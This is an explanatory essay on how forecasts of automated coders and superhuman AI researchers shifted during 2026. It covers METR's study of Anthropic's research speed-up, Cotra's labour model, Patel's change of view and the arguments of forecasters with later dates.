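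In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered one possible explanation for the spring's rapid progress, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers far more productive, but found other explanations more plausible. For example, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, cost about five times more, which suggested that it was simply about five times larger.

By August the AI Futures Project had a second way to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolated "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They preferred it to the time horizon because nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

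In the simple version, the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain therefore has to double 4.2 times to grow from 1 to 19, which it does by May 2028.

The starting value of 2 was a compromise between widely different estimates. METR's second trial of programmers had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff had reported 4. A starting value of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

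There were good reasons to doubt the fourfold productivity figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee think, write, code and hold meetings at four times the normal speed, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, and METR suspected that even those answers were too high.

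The August forecasts were only slightly shorter overall. Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030 and Kokotajlo's was November 2027. Both forecasts were conditional on companies going as fast as the technology allowed.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks on the study. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

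The published case depends mainly on an internal version of Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests into one score. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's best score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since. METR put the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence they had seen, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

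Anyone who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public scores were compatible with a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change of pace. Scores from newer, unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible. The arrival of reasoning models doesn't easily explain the doubling either. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to those models, but that acceleration began around April 2024, so METR's "before" period already includes it.

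METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that AI helps researchers try far more of the experiments they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to program. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff reported "signs of life".

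### Ten times the labour

Researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress, though a doubling may sound modest beside the fiftyfold speed-up in *AI 2027*. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from growth in training compute as well as from better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because (1 + 3) / 2 = 2.

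Better algorithms in turn need experiments as well as researchers. Cotra used a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour) × √(computing power for experiments)

Tripling the pace with no extra computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra allowed for uncertainty in the first step and got a range of about four to nine. She then raised the estimate to about ten, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

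Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, saying that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but this came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, so the agreement is weak support. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

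### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By this they meant AI that a company would rather rely on alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

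They calculated that METR's estimates implied a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra speed instead gives 1.8. That difference is small compared with METR's own range of 1.3 to 3, which implies a speed-up from AI of between 1.2 and 2.4 on the logarithmic method.

Their model had not predicted this. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. His August estimates for coding were an uplift of 2, with the gain doubling every five months, which implies an uplift of about 2.5 in November. But by Cotra's method, researchers would have to work nearly six times faster to produce a speed-up of 1.7, even before allowing for diminishing returns. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

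They then made new forecasts in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much more AI helps with each point on the ability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
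| Keep only runs of the old model that reach a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Much of the data behind these dates comes from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The February date is the most doubtful. If a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the model may be wrong, and the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues got a later date when they also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that ruled out many of the fastest-growing runs.

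The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went further. He gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

### Ahead of the scenario and behind it

Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up in research due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though in August they had put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Both can be true because benchmark scores reflect all progress so far, including the slower months of 2025, while the speed-up measures only the current pace.

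AI may also have become more useful to researchers than its test scores suggest. Lifland and colleagues inferred that each extra point on the ability index had recently added more to research speed than the point before. That is plausible, because a small improvement can save a great deal of time if it lets users leave an agent alone for a day instead of checking it every ten minutes.

The five-month lead is uncertain, however, because the scenario's multipliers count only algorithmic progress. By Cotra's method, an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic speed-up of about 2.4. The scenario has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so 2.4 in November is roughly on schedule.

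Second Thoughts noted earlier in 2026 that the forecasters' own estimate put AI's help with research at 17% of what the scenario predicted. The estimate went from 17% to ahead of schedule in less than a year, so either the speed-up was very abrupt or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

### Weak points in the evidence

Most of the evidence METR found most informative is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR quotes the company as saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers therefore cannot verify the 80%, the most important number in the forecast.

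METR has a better claim to that trust than the company heads of early 2025, because it had much less to gain. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also disclosed that it might lose access in future because of its willingness to criticise redactions.

The published figure of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow for a period before October 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

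When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the true ratio were 1.4 and AI were responsible for 80% of it, researchers would need to be working only about 2.6 times faster. That is almost exactly what Kokotajlo's August estimates implied for November, so he would have had little reason to change his forecast.

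Self-reports are no better as evidence. METR's first trial of programmers showed that people can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) complained that the company's staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the overall risk.

One piece of evidence is harder to dismiss as hype because an outside evaluator, METR, was readier than Anthropic to say that AI was advancing quickly. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest earlier pace, with AI as the plausible cause. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, working from the private version of Anthropic's report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the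 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

Press coverage again broadened the claim. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, introduced the finding as an approximate doubling of the speed at which Anthropic develops its AI systems. METR drew its conclusion about well-specified tasks and was unsure how far the gains carried over to other work.

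### Patel's reversal

On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

He cited METR's report, along with figures from the companies. By Anthropic's count, Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of AI users among the researchers had gone from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. (The second figure measures spending and not results, so it is the weaker evidence.)

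But Patel's main argument was about mathematics. He quoted Toby Ord's observation that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields, and answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. He thought this limitation would matter even less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants a method that works. Testing thousands of ideas to find the few that improve a model would be enormously valuable.

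His example was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. According to his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers already knew its main ingredients. An AI that kept trying new combinations of ideas might have done so. The example benefits from hindsight, since it's much easier to see which ideas belong together after somebody has combined them. Still, a company that can afford to test thousands of combinations doesn't need to know in advance which one will work.

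Patel still thought that models were poor at learning on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but still can't be his video editor. But he had changed his estimate of how long that weakness would last. He now expected automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to fix the weakness along the way. A member of the *AI 2027* team had made much the same argument to him in 2025.

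Cindy Wu objected that researchers have to define a measure before AI can improve it, and that turning vague abilities into measurable ones is most of the work of making AGI. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He answered the objection that progress depends on data from experts by citing a study he had paid for, which compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better designs did, but most of the gain came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers do without expertise in other fields.

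This is a good reply on whether anyone can check AI research, but a weaker one on how much computing the checks require. A computer can verify a proof with little computation. A company may have to train a full-sized model to find out whether a new training method still works at that scale, and it can't do that thousands of times.

### Those with later dates

Erdil, who had moved to Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

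They disagreed mostly about whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil accepted that this was possible, but thought there was too little evidence that the acceleration would last long.

METR's study does not settle this. It suggests that AI is already speeding up research, but a loop can double the pace and then stall. By Cotra's own reasoning, discoveries get harder, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at twice its old pace. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

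Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. In 2025 he had forecast about 2045 for remote work alone, so his timeline had shortened by at least five years, bringing it closer to those of the people he was arguing with.

Expert panels gave even later dates than the November forecasts. In June the median date in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey was 2050, under a strict definition of AGI. The survey came before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report, and Todd had found that the panel's members usually underestimated progress. Some of the gap between 2050 and 2027 also exists because AGI under the strict definition is a different event, which would happen later.

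Marcus had still not changed his mind in September, when he judged that almost none of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage had been solved. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption would hold even if Kokotajlo were right about 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, took a position between the two camps. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as expected rather than just possible. He also thought they should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying the same thing all along. That criticism is a little unfair, since the companies had an interest in being believed and it was reasonable to wait for somebody else to look at the data.
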